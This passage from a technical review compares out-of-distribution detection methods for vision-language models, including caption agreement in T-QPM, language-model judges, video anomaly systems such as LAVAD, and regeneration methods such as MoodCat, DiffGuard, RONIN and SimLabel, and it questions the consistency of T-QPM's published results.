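| COCO | 41.53 | 17.42 | 8.61 | 0.89 | 16.40 | 6.20 |
| ImageNet | 17.58 | 5.97 | 9.51 | 3.65 | 11.20 | 4.10 |
| Flickr30K | 21.62 | 7.96 | 6.03 | 1.63 | 14.10 | 5.10 |
| CC12M | 10.23 | 2.56 | 7.35 | 0.46 | 10.30 | 2.70 |
| Visual Genome | 44.42 | 16.18 | 23.06 | 11.85 | 22.80 | 10.40 |

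T-QPM does better than DPM in every comparison, usually with half the error or less. With CLEAR100 as ID and COCO as OOD, its AUROC was 96.66%, against 88.16% for DPM. By step 8 the images had changed and both detectors did worse on this pair, with an FPR95 of 20.51% for T-QPM and 46.73% for DPM.

LoCoOp, which learns its prompts from ID images and uses no captions, is a stronger baseline than DPM, with an FPR95 of 24.80% on the same pair at step 2. T-QPM's FPR95 is about 7 points lower than LoCoOp's and 24 points lower than DPM's.

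T-QPM also differs from DPM in more than its captions, for example in its learned weights and in the separate patterns for each time step. The sweep of $\gamma$ is better evidence about captions because it changes only the weight of caption agreement. These are the AUROCs in percent for CLEAR100 against COCO:

| Weight of caption agreement ($\gamma$) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 84.2 |
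| 0.02 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| 0.05 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| 0.10 | 96.3 | 94.1 |
| 0.15 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| 0.20 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| 0.30 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| 0.50 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

Without caption agreement, T-QPM performs slightly worse than DPM, so its whole advantage on this pair depends on the subtraction. The other terms matter less. With ViT-B/16, setting $\beta$ to 0 lowers the AUROC from 96.3% to 91.2%, and setting $\eta$ to 0 lowers it to 94.1%.

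The sweep doesn't include negative values of $\gamma$, which would add caption agreement instead of subtracting it. But subtracting does seem right on this benchmark, since the AUROC rises by 2.4 points when $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 0.02, and adding a little caption agreement would probably have lowered it. The best weight may be partly specific to COCO, which was used both for the sweep and as a test collection.

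### Where the captions come from

For subtraction to help this much, the OOD captions must match the class names better than the ID captions do, at least among images with similar image scores. If the captions described both groups accurately, the ID captions should normally match better. The source of the captions could explain the discrepancy.

The OOD captions come with the datasets. T-QPM doesn't generate captions from test images, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with a captioner. Naiknaware and Sekeh describe the extra computation as negligible, but that computation includes only encoding an existing caption.

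They never state where the captions for ID images come from. They define the ID training data as images with labels, yet the formula for the threshold needs a caption for every training image. The possible sources would have very different effects:

- **No caption.** If the program sets the caption terms to zero for ID images, only OOD images lose points. A COCO caption with a cosine of 0.65 would cost its image 0.065, more than twice the gap between the horse's and the alpaca's image scores. The AUROC would rise whatever the captions described. But a larger $\gamma$ would then only push the OOD scores further down, so this can't explain why the AUROC falls again beyond 0.1 or 0.15.
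- **The class prompt.** Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, pair ID images that lack captions with prompts for their classes. Such a prompt has a cosine close to 1 with its own class, so with $\gamma$ at 0.1 an ID image would lose about 0.1, more than most OOD images. Subtraction should then have made detection worse.
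- **The same uninformative text for every ID image.** An empty caption, for instance, may match the class names less well than most COCO captions do. The detector would then mostly be recognising which dataset an image came from. This could also produce a peak in the sweep, because OOD captions that match worse than the empty one would gain from a large $\gamma$.
- **Real descriptions.** If ID images had captions as informative as COCO's, adding caption agreement should work better than subtracting it, unless something else is wrong with the test.

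One such problem could be that the OOD images include known classes. The paper doesn't mention removing them. Core50 consists of household objects, including cups, scissors, mobile phones and remote controls, and COCO has a category for each. Suppose a COCO photograph shows a cup and has the caption "a cup of coffee on a table". This image is ID for a system that knows cups, but the test counts it as OOD. Subtracting caption agreement makes the detector more likely to reject the image, which the test counts as a success.

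This would improve the results only if the ID captions name their classes less clearly than the COCO captions do. It is unclear from the results across datasets how much this matters. DPM did worst on COCO and Visual Genome, which contain many everyday objects and probably share many classes with CLEAR100. Yet T-QPM's largest proportional improvement for CLEAR100 was on CC12M, where it cut the FPR95 by 75%, compared with 58% on COCO.

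Shuffling the captions would help separate these explanations. Each image would get the caption of another image from the same dataset, and the detector would be run again. The captions would keep the style and typical subjects of their dataset but would no longer describe the images they were paired with. If the AUROC stayed near 96%, the detector would be using the captions to tell the datasets apart. If it dropped to the level without captions, the improvement would depend on each caption matching its image. Naiknaware and Sekeh report no such test.

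A second control would discard all the original captions and have one captioner describe both the ID and OOD images using the same instruction. This would also be closer to real use, where photographs seldom come with human-written descriptions.

### Results that don't fit together

T-QPM's published figures also contradict one another. For CLEAR100 against COCO with ViT-B/16, the main results give an FPR95 of 17.42% and an AUROC of 96.66% at step 2. The experiment that removes one loss at a time gives 10.28% and 97.81% for the full method on what seems to be the same pair. A different time step can't explain the gap, because the best figures for this pair over all ten steps are 13.64% and 97.37%.

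The full method in that experiment includes a fourth loss, $L_{\text{OOD}}$, which the paper never defines. It may account for the better figures, but then the experiment tests a different method. Removing the classification loss $L_{\text{ID}}$ raised the FPR95 from 10.28% to 21.72%, which is also inconsistent with the formulas, because $L_{\text{ID}}$ cannot affect the fused score when CLIP is frozen.

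A possible explanation is that the code trains more than two weights. The description of the experiments mentions a "projection module" that is updated in training, but the formulas contain none. Such a module could also explain why T-QPM classifies ID images more accurately than DPM. The fused score can't explain this, because it gives each image a single number and doesn't affect which class fits best. But some of the accuracies are odd in themselves, such as those at step 7 on CLEAR100, where T-QPM classified 99.45% of the compressed images correctly and only 97.85% of the clean ones.

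Other figures look too regular to have been measured separately. On Core50, each of the ten FPR95 values (two detectors on five OOD collections) is the same at steps 7 and 8 to two decimals, while the AUROCs differ. On CLEAR100, LoCoOp's FPR95 rises by exactly 6.0 points between the early and late steps for every OOD collection, and MCM's rises by exactly 8.2.

T-QPM is weak evidence that captions improve detection, because of these contradictions and because the source of the ID captions is unknown. It is even weaker evidence for subtracting caption scores in a system that generates its own captions.

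### Combining scores without captions

Other recent detectors combine several scores without using a caption. *DualCnst* (Le, He and colleagues, 2025) generates pictures from the names of known classes and of likely OOD classes, then compares the test image with both the names and the pictures. The extra evidence comes from the class names, so the datasets' own captions can't influence it.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, also fuse four scores, but they add all of them. Their detector, MM-Log, uses two versions of CLIP's image encoder, the original and one fine-tuned on a few labelled images of each known class. It also has two versions of the class prompts, the usual "a photo of a ..." and one adjusted by training. Let $z_0$ and $z_a$ be the image vectors from the original and the fine-tuned encoder, and $t_0$ and $t_a$ the text vectors of the original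 and the adjusted prompt for a class. The score for that class is

$$S_k=z_0\cdot t_0+z_0\cdot t_a+z_a\cdot t_0+z_a\cdot t_a=(z_0+z_a)\cdot(t_0+t_a),$$

and the detection score is $\log\sum_k e^{S_k}$.

Fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts. If all the training photographs of horses show green fields, the fine-tuned encoder may closely match an alpaca in a green field to the adjusted prompt for "horse". The original CLIP did not learn this shortcut, so the other three terms should remain lower. For a real horse, all four should be high. Agreement among the four terms is therefore evidence that an image is ID, as in the basic test.

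The table shows the average FPR95 in percent when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are known. The far-OOD column covers the four older collections from NegLabel's test, and the near-OOD column covers OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O.

| Terms in the score | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and prompt only | 42.6 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned image and adjusted prompt only | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| Both of these | 46.6 | 68.7 |
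| All except the original pair | 19.9 | 41.6 |
| All four | 18.5 | 41.3 |

The sum of the original pair and the fine-tuned pair did worse than either pair alone. Nearly all the improvement from combining scores came from the mixed terms. With all four terms, MM-Log's far-OOD result is better than NegLabel's 25.4%, although NegLabel needs no labelled images.

Tamang and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed $4\cos(\alpha_z/2)\cos(\alpha_t/2)$, where $\alpha_z$ is the angle between the two image vectors and $\alpha_t$ the angle between the two text vectors. A large angle between either pair therefore limits the score. This limit may rarely matter in practice, because the original image–text cosine seldom exceeds about 0.3. That usually keeps the score below 3.3, and an angle has to reach about 70 degrees before the proven limit is lower. Tamang and colleagues also note that the proof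 doesn't show these angles are larger for OOD images, which only experiments can establish.

Sekeh and Wisell use data to choose the sign of the second term, in a system that learns one set of classes after another. The score starts with the image's match with the current class names. It then adds the image's match with an earlier set of names if the two sets have similar images and texts, and subtracts it otherwise. If the current classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse", a match with "zebra" from an earlier set of "wolf" and "zebra" would count in favour of ID, while a match with "truck" from an earlier set of "car" and "truck" would count against it. Under assumptions about how similar the sets are and how closely OOD images match the class names, they prove that this score accepts no more OOD images than MCM does at a suitably adjusted threshold.

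The same approach could work for captions, but it would need different data. Sekeh and Wisell measure similarity between two sets of classes the system has already learned, whereas the right sign for caption agreement depends on OOD images the developer hasn't seen. As a stand-in for those images, a developer could caption a collection of unrelated images, remove any that show a known class, and check whether the remaining captions match the class names less well than the captions of ID images with similar image scores.

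## Letting a language model judge whether the description fits

In the basic test, a cosine threshold rejected the pony along with the alpaca, although a pony is a horse. A language model can instead judge the captions by the ordinary meanings of their words. Given the choices "cat", "dog", "horse" and "none of these", almost any current model will label a pony "horse" and an alpaca "none of these".

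### From a description to a score

The method has four steps.

1. A captioner describes the image without seeing the class list.
2. The developer writes down what the system expects. For a classifier this is the list of known classes, and for a security camera it might be a sentence about normal activity.
3. A language model receives both texts and judges whether the description fits.
4. A program turns the answer into a score and compares it with a threshold.

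*Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for steps 2 and 3, although it was written for text items, not captions. The prompt lists the known classes and asks for the matching class or "none", a short explanation, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also includes a line telling the model to assume an item is OOD if the match is uncertain. Like the captioning instruction, this line should stay the same once the developer has set the threshold. The developer can also use the prompt to clarify cases that cosine similarity leaves unclear, such as whether a statue of a horse counts as a horse.

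A verdict alone is hard to use as a score. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) had a language model sort text items into known classes or OOD, with 500 of each per dataset. Accuracy was between 72% and 84% on four datasets, but the verdicts had no scores attached, so a developer could not make the detector stricter or more lenient.

Suppose a judge answers "fits" for 92 of 100 ID images and 15 of 100 OOD images. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 88.5%. But the FPR95 is 100%, because accepting 95 ID images requires accepting the "doesn't fit" answers too, and therefore every OOD image.

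The probabilities behind the answer solve much of this problem. If the judge gives "fits" a probability of 0.97 for a horse and 0.55 for a mule, both answers come out as "fits", but the probabilities still rank the horse higher. In general, with $v(a)$ for the value of answer $a$ and $p(a\mid x)$ for its probability, the score is

$$S(x)=\sum_a v(a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, compared this score with the bare answer, using four models that look at images directly. The models had to find defects and unusual events rather than check class membership, but the scoring problem is the same. When the models answered yes or no, scoring with the probabilities instead of the bare answer raised the average AUROC from 69.6% to 88.9% on one set of product photographs and from 58.4% to 81.1% on another.

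Asking for a finer rating helped less. On a scale from 0 to 9 with one decimal place, the models could give 91 different answers, but on surveillance video they used only about 13. If a commercial service doesn't reveal answer probabilities, a developer can ask several times and average the answers, which recovered part of the difference in Song and Lee's tests. These methods don't calibrate the scores. A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that the image is ID, so the developer still has to use ID images to set the threshold.

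### Describing what the known classes look like

Step 2 can include more than class names. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 list visual features of each known class, such as a "long, flowing tail" for a goldfish. CLIP does all the matching, so the language model never judges an image. But the results show what can go wrong when a language model writes the list of features to expect.

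The descriptions helped CLIP choose among known classes but made it worse at rejecting unknown ones. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.0%, while the FPR95 rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Accuracy improved on all five datasets that Dai and colleagues tried, and OOD detection got worse on four of them. Some features were wrong, such as a "featherless head" for "hen". The descriptions also raised the similarity of OOD images to their closest known class. This could happen even with accurate features, since many animals other than goldfish have a small mouth and black eyes.

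To filter the descriptions, Dai and colleagues check whether repeated answers from the language model lead to the same pictures:

1. The language model writes several feature lists for each class.
2. For each list, CLIP retrieves the 50 best-matching images from a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones.
3. Two lists agree if they share more than 45 of their 50 images.
4. The confidence for the class is the share of lists in the largest group that agree. If it is below 0.5, the detector uses only the class name.

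In the paper's illustration, the features for "basketball" include a weight of 20 ounces, which no photograph can show, and the filter discards the whole list.

The full detector also runs an object detector that can name 600 kinds of object. With $T_k$ for the texts that represent class $k$ and $V(x)$ for the names of the detected objects, the score for a class is

$$s_k(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T_k}\cos\big(f(x),g(t)\big)+\operatorname*{mean}_{v\in V(x),\,t\in T_k}\cos\big(g(v),g(t)\big).$$

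The second term resembles caption agreement with a caption's nouns. The detector then applies MCM's softmax to these class scores. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the four older OOD collections.

| Text for each class | Image term only | With object names |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 42.74 | 42.13 |
| All descriptions | 48.99 | 47.87 |
| Filtered descriptions | 40.45 | 37.71 |

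This is one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of adding a comparison between two texts. With class names alone, the object names barely helped, and with a larger version of CLIP they raised the FPR95 from 38.2% to 40.3%. They helped more with filtered descriptions, probably because an object such as a mirror matches a feature of a barber shop better than it matches the words "barber shop".

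The filter made the largest difference on photographs of plants, where it cut the full detector's FPR95 from 48.3% to 22.9%. It also worked better than asking the language model whether its own features were correct, with an average FPR95 of 37.7% compared with 40.8%. However, the filter tests consistency, so a false feature that the model repeats every time can pass. The image pool came from ImageNet's training set, so the method used unlabelled pictures of the known classes. Even with these pictures, its average is well behind the 25.4% that NegLabel later reached with a fixed word list.

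### Robots that read descriptions of a scene

A language model can also consider how objects relate to one another. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used one to catch semantic anomalies, their term for unusual combinations of familiar things. Their examples come from real driving failures, such as a billboard showing a stop sign and a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The stop sign belongs to a known class, so it isn't OOD in that sense, and the car's object detector may label it correctly, but the car still shouldn't stop for it.

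In a driving simulator, an object detector described the scene twice a second, using phrases that paired an object with a context such as "on a billboard". GPT-3.5 then answered four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. Finally, it classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

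The table compares this monitor with two older methods. SCOD estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and the Mahalanobis method measures how unusual the image's features are.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, automatic descriptions | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, corrected descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

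The monitor is credited with catching an anomaly if it raises an alarm at any moment while the anomaly is in view, so the detection rates look better than they would if each frame were scored separately. The corrected descriptions show that most of the mistakes began before the language model read the descriptions. The object detector sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model then reasonably raised an alarm about the nonexistent billboard.

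The language model also made mistakes. It took "house on the sidewalk" to mean a house blocking the way, and in two cases, changing the order of the objects in the description reversed its verdict. It also depended heavily on the worked examples in its prompt. It caught only 9% of the object detector's errors, compared with SCOD's 80% at a similar rate of false alarms, because it couldn't tell from a description that the description itself was wrong.

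Elhafsi and colleagues also tested the approach on a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the scenes with an object that resembled a block or bowl, and 16% of those with an unrelated object. It missed a light brown hat beside an orange bowl, for example, where the colours look similar but the words "light brown" and "orange" don't show that.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) goes back to vectors for the first check, mainly because a language model is slow. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason through an answer over the internet, while a small text encoder took 0.03 seconds on the robot's own computer. The encoder turns each description into a vector, and the monitor compares it with vectors of descriptions recorded during normal operation. The monitor calls a language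 model only when none is similar enough, and the model then decides whether the new object matters. In one test, a drone detected an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

Comparing vectors was faster and more accurate than asking a language model. In a text-only test about an air taxi, the best encoder classified 94% of scenes correctly, against 86% for GPT-4 with reasoning. But only the encoder had a record of normal scenes, so the test doesn't prove that cosine similarity works better than a language model judge. It suggests that, if a developer has ID images, a caption may be easier to assess against their captions than against a bare class name.

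Text also helped when the background changed. When Sinha and colleagues removed all normal images of the test routes from the record, a monitor based on CLIP's image vectors raised false alarms on 57% of normal scenes. The best text encoder did so on only 19%, because new scenery hardly changes a list of the objects on the road. However, the text encoder received corrected descriptions. In the main driving test, its accuracy was 94% with these and 70% with automatic ones.

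### Video frames and poor captions

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* (Zanella, Menapace and colleagues, 2024) applies the four steps to surveillance video. Its system, LAVAD, captions frames with BLIP-2 and prompts Llama 2 to rate each scene from 0 (standard) to 1 (suspicious), in steps of 0.1. The prompt instructs the model to answer as a law enforcement agency would.

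This method worked poorly with one raw caption per frame: the AUROC was between 59% and 64%, depending on the captioner and the language model. Some captions were garbled, and others left out the event. In a video of a shooting, for example, one caption described a man walking in front of a car with a child in his arms.

LAVAD therefore lets each frame borrow a better caption from elsewhere in the same video. If $C$ is the set of all the video's captions, frame $x_i$ gets

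$$\hat c_i=\arg\max_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x_i),g(c)\big),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are here the encoders of ImageBind, a model similar to CLIP. A security camera films the same place for a long time, so a good description of one frame often suits many others. The language model then summarises the captions from a ten-second window and rates the summary. Finally, LAVAD averages the ratings of similar moments. The full system reached an AUROC of 80.3%, which fell to 76.5% without the borrowed captions and to about 73% without either the summaries or the averaging.

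Borrowing only works if at least one caption in the set is right and the encoder ranks it above the others. If no caption mentions the gun, the replacement won't either. A still photograph has no neighbouring frames, so a system would have to generate several captions for it. *MoniTor* (2025) does something similar for live video, where later frames aren't available yet. It generates five captions per frame, pools them with those of the previous five frames, and keeps the ten that best match the current image.

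Processing all this text is slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) measured about two seconds per frame for LAVAD and 1.7 for the successor it proposes. It also lists noisy captions as one of the main things that still hurt performance.

### Showing the model the image and asking directly

A multimodal model can judge the image without an intermediate caption. *Probe-VAD* (2026) gives the main reason to do so, which is that a judge that reads only a caption can't recover what the caption left out. Two of the experiments above allow a rough comparison.

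In Zanella and colleagues' test, LLaVA rated single frames directly and got an AUROC of 72.8%, well above the 59–64% from single captions. LAVAD beat it only by adding information from other frames. Sinha and colleagues' driving test used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes accepted.

| Input and model | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
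|---|---|---|---|
| Description, GPT-4 | 74% | 19% | 78% |
| Description, GPT-3 with reasoning | 89% | 26% | 82% |
| Image, GPT-4V | 97% | 27% | 85% |
| Image, GPT-4V with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Direct questioning did better here, but the descriptions came from the same object detector that had detected billboards that weren't there. A better captioner would narrow the gap.

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, tested directly whether models could judge if an image belonged to a known class. They showed each model an image and the names of 200 ImageNet classes, plus the option "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence for every option. They then applied a softmax to all the confidences and used the highest value for a known class as the score. The prompt needed both an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution example, because models given only one example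 tended to copy it.

| Model | Valid answers | FPR95, plants | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, all OOD | AUROC, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 2.1% | 22.3% | 23.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 9.2% | 52.9% | 49.0% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 42.8% | 62.3% | 61.4% | 83.5% |

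GPT-4o accepted far fewer OOD images than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, including on the difficult NINCO collection. But Kim and colleagues excluded answers that broke the required format, about one in seven of GPT-4o's. A deployed system would have to handle those images, and if most of them were hard, including them would worsen the scores.

InternVL2-76B shows the problem with tied scores again. Its AUROC for plants was 95.6%, but its FPR95 was 100%. This would happen if it gave more than 5% of the ID images the same minimum score as most of the plants. Answer probabilities might have separated those ID images from the plants.

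These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The more recent tests by Song and Lee cover defects and events instead of class lists. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a narrower check on each object. It takes the class names that an object detector has predicted, prompts a second image model, SAM3, to find those classes in the same picture, and uses the result to identify OOD objects.

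Direct questioning can bias a model towards the listed classes. Kim and colleagues found that models could often recognise fine-grained classes but still tended to avoid answers outside the list in the prompt. The basic test prevents this by hiding the class list from the captioner. A developer could combine the two methods by asking the model to name the main object first, then showing it the class list with the image still available. The model would answer "alpaca" before seeing "horse", and it could check the picture again for details that its description had missed. If it had already mistaken the alpaca for a horse, though, its second answer might only repeat the error.

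## Other tests of consistency between image and text

If a classifier labels an alpaca "horse", a program can check that label without a caption. It can redraw the image as a horse and measure how much it changes, or test whether the image also fits related names such as "pony". Researchers have also studied how an image matches dozens of general texts, but to find deliberately altered images rather than unknown objects.

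### Redrawing the image from its label

Yang, Gao and Xu (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking*, introduced MoodCat, which works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels the image.
2. The program hides a random 10% to 30% of the image.
3. An image generator, trained on ID images and their labels, redraws the picture from the visible part and the predicted label.
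4. Three scorers compare the new picture with the original, and the system rejects the image if any of them finds too large a difference.

The label "horse" helps the generator fill in the hidden parts of a real horse correctly. If the picture shows an alpaca instead, the generator adds parts of a horse, so the new picture differs more from the original.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and six OOD collections, MoodCat had an average FPR95 of 38.8%. The energy score, which uses only the classifier's raw outputs, averaged 50.0% but did better than MoodCat on images of house numbers. MoodCat's label mattered much more than hiding part of the image. When Yang and colleagues removed the label from the generator, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images rose from 42.0% to 86.9%, probably because a generator without a label can restore unfamiliar pictures too. In a separate comparison, hiding part of the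 image lowered the FPR95 from 40.7% to 36.2%.

The redrawn picture's contribution is less clear. Two of the scorers are standard measures of image similarity, which alone reached AUROCs of only 74% and 72%. The third, a small network trained to recognise pictures redrawn from a wrong label, reached 89% alone. But this network also receives the original image and the label, so it could learn to compare those two and ignore the redrawn picture. Running it without the redrawn picture would show how much the picture contributes.

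MoodCat also looks weaker compared with CLIP. On the three CIFAR splits used to test ZOC, MoodCat's AUROC was about 89%, while ZOC's was between 93% and 98%. But MoodCat learned only from small CIFAR images, and CLIP had far more training data.

### DiffGuard

MoodCat's type of generator is hard to train on ImageNet. *DiffGuard* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. It first runs this process backwards, turning the input image into a noisy version from which the model could recover it. It then removes the noise again while steering the picture towards the predicted label.

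One version of DiffGuard steers by changing the model's estimate of the noise. If $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the estimate for the noisy picture $x_t$ without a label and $\epsilon(x_t,y)$ the estimate with label $y$, the program uses

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

The parameter $\omega$ sets how strongly the label steers the image. The alpaca stays an alpaca and looks ID if $\omega$ is too small, while even a real horse turns into a different horse if it is too large. To limit unwanted changes to ID images, DiffGuard steers only the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier and restores the rest without a label. Another version steers with the classifier and stops adding noise once the image has degraded by a set amount.

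The table gives average results in percent. The OOD images for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and those for ImageNet come from four collections. The ImageNet rows for DiffGuard use the version that steers with the classifier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 87.4 | 48.1 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Distance to nearest ID images | 90.6 | 49.2 | 80.8 | 71.7 |
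| DiffGuard | 90.9 | 49.1 | 76.6 | 79.4 |
| DiffGuard with ideal labels | 98.4 | 7.5 | 89.7 | 48.7 |

On CIFAR-10, DiffGuard performs about as well as measuring the distance to the nearest ID images, and on ImageNet it performs worse. It is more useful as a supplement to the distance method. When Gao and colleagues used it only for images on which the distance method gave uncertain results, the ImageNet FPR95 fell from 71.7% to 63.4%.

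The last row uses the true label for every ID image and a random label for every OOD image, instead of the classifier's labels. Gao and colleagues conclude that DiffGuard would improve with a more accurate classifier. This is plausible, because when the classifier labels a dog "cat", DiffGuard redraws the dog as a cat and then rejects the image. But the random labels also make the OOD images easier to catch. A real classifier labels an alpaca "horse", which requires few changes to the picture, whereas a random label such as "teapot" requires many. The last row therefore overstates what a better classifier could achieve.

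The generator can fail even when the label is correct. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* (2023) shows ID images that the model redrew badly because they were dark, nearly monochrome or taken from an unusual distance. It also shows OOD images that resembled the predicted class so closely that they barely changed when redrawn. DiffGuard is also slow, taking about 20 seconds per image on one graphics card for the version in the table and about two for the faster version.

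### Redrawing single objects

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Its method, RONIN, needs no training images. It erases most of the image inside each box and has Stable Diffusion fill the gap, using the predicted label as the prompt.

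RONIN then compares the original object, the new object and the label. With $u$ for the cosine between the original and the label, $v$ for that between the two objects, and $w$ for that between the new object and the label, the score is

$$S=\frac{u^2\,v}{w}.$$

Suppose a horse has $u=0.28$ and $v=0.8$, an alpaca labelled "horse" has $u=0.25$ and $v=0.6$, and $w$ is 0.29 for both. The horse scores 0.216 and the alpaca 0.129, so the horse's score is 67% higher even though its cosine with the label is only 12% higher. Dividing by $w$ corrects for labels that match poorly even with pictures generated from them.

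With the everyday objects of PASCAL VOC as the known classes, RONIN had an FPR95 of 25.4% on COCO objects and 18.9% on OpenImages objects, compared with 29.5% and 24.6% for the best baseline. On driving scenes RONIN's advantage was smaller, and it only tied with the best baseline on one of the two OOD collections.

Most of the signal still comes from $u$, the comparison of the original object with its label, which CLIP can do without redrawing anything. Leaving out $u$ raised the FPR95 for PASCAL VOC to 65.2% and 68.9%. Leaving out $v$, the comparison of the two pictures, raised it to 30.9% and 37.0%, so that comparison also helps, especially on OpenImages.

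The size of the erased area also affects detection. According to the paper's supplement, *Detecting Out of Distribution Objects* (2026), erasing a small area leaves so much of the object visible that even an OOD object is redrawn nearly unchanged. Erasing the whole box removes too many clues, so ID objects change as well. RONIN also fails on small, partly hidden or badly lit objects, which Stable Diffusion can't redraw convincingly.

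For near-OOD objects, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 list five lookalikes of each class and told the generator to avoid them. On a small set that included horses against zebras and dogs against foxes, this lowered the FPR95 from 7.8% to 5.7%, or by about six objects. Their example list for "horse" contains "donkey", "zebra", "mule", "camel" and "pony". But a pony is a horse, and a generator that avoids ponies would make a real one look more like an OOD object, so this method can repeat the basic test's mistake with the pony.

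Regeneration can catch unknown objects only because the label comes from the list of known classes. *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead guides the diffusion model with CLIP's vector for the image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an OOD image. If the image shows an alpaca, the vector represents an alpaca whether or not that is a known class, so a generator that can draw alpacas may reproduce the image well. The method therefore depends on a generator that has learned mainly the known classes. An accurate caption, such as "an alpaca standing in a field", would cause the same problem with a general image generator.

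### Consistency across related class names

A photograph of a great white shark should match "great white shark" best, but it should also match "tiger shark" and "hammerhead shark" fairly well. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SimLabel*, use this to detect images that match one class name by accident. Their detector needs only CLIP and a set $D_k$ of related names for each known class $k$. With $s_k$ for the image's cosine with class $k$, the adjusted match is

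$$a_k(x)=s_k(x)+\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{d\in D_k}\cos\big(f(x),g(t_d)\big).$$

SimLabel then applies MCM's softmax to these values, at temperature 1, and uses the highest probability as the score.

Zou and colleagues expect an OOD image to match the related names unevenly, but the formula doesn't measure unevenness. Two related names with cosines of 0.20 and 0.20 add as much as two with 0.10 and 0.30. In one of the paper's examples, the related names match about equally well. CLIP labels an OOD image "ruffed grouse" with a cosine of about 0.27, while "partridge", "quail" and three other related birds all score between 0.198 and 0.204. These scores are well below the one for "ruffed grouse" and lower the average, which suggests that the image is OOD.

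The choice of related names makes a large difference. Zou and colleagues tried three sources: a hierarchy that groups the classes, GPT-4, and ID images. To get names from ID images, they took the images that CLIP assigned to each class, recorded which other class names also scored high, and kept the six most frequent. The table gives FPR95 in percent for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the average covers the four older OOD collections.

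| Source of related names | Plants | Textures | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 32.2 | 58.0 | 43.6 |
| Class hierarchy | 30.1 | 72.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4 | 19.1 | 56.7 | 42.7 |
| ID images | 15.3 | 53.7 | 36.5 |

The hierarchy did worse than using no related names. Zou and colleagues attribute this to its uneven groups. For example, five kinds of domestic cat form one group, while "water tower" is the only member of its group and so has no related names. The best version needs images of the known classes, though not their labels, and its FPR95 is still well above NegLabel's 25.4%.

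The names chosen from images aren't always related in meaning to the class. Those for "great white shark" include "snorkel" and "swimming cap", presumably because these often appear in pictures of water. SimLabel may therefore recognise typical surroundings as well as related objects, and "snorkel" could raise the score of a photograph of an unknown fish as much as that of a photograph of a shark.

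SimLabel and ZOC treat similar words in opposite ways. In ZOC, "puppy" makes a real dog look OOD, whereas SimLabel would treat it as a related name for "dog" and raise the image's score. This avoids the problem with synonyms, but it can also raise the scores of OOD images that resemble a known class. A photograph of a mule fits "horse", "pony" and "donkey", so all three names would support the wrong label.

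Despite this risk, SimLabel improved near-OOD detection in a small test. The FPR95 fell from 5.0% to 3.2% when a set of 10 ImageNet classes was known and a set of 20 was unknown, and from 17.4% to 12.0% when the sets were swapped. A system whose only known classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse" would have to get related names from a language model, because its own list is too short to supply them.

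### Response profiles for altered images

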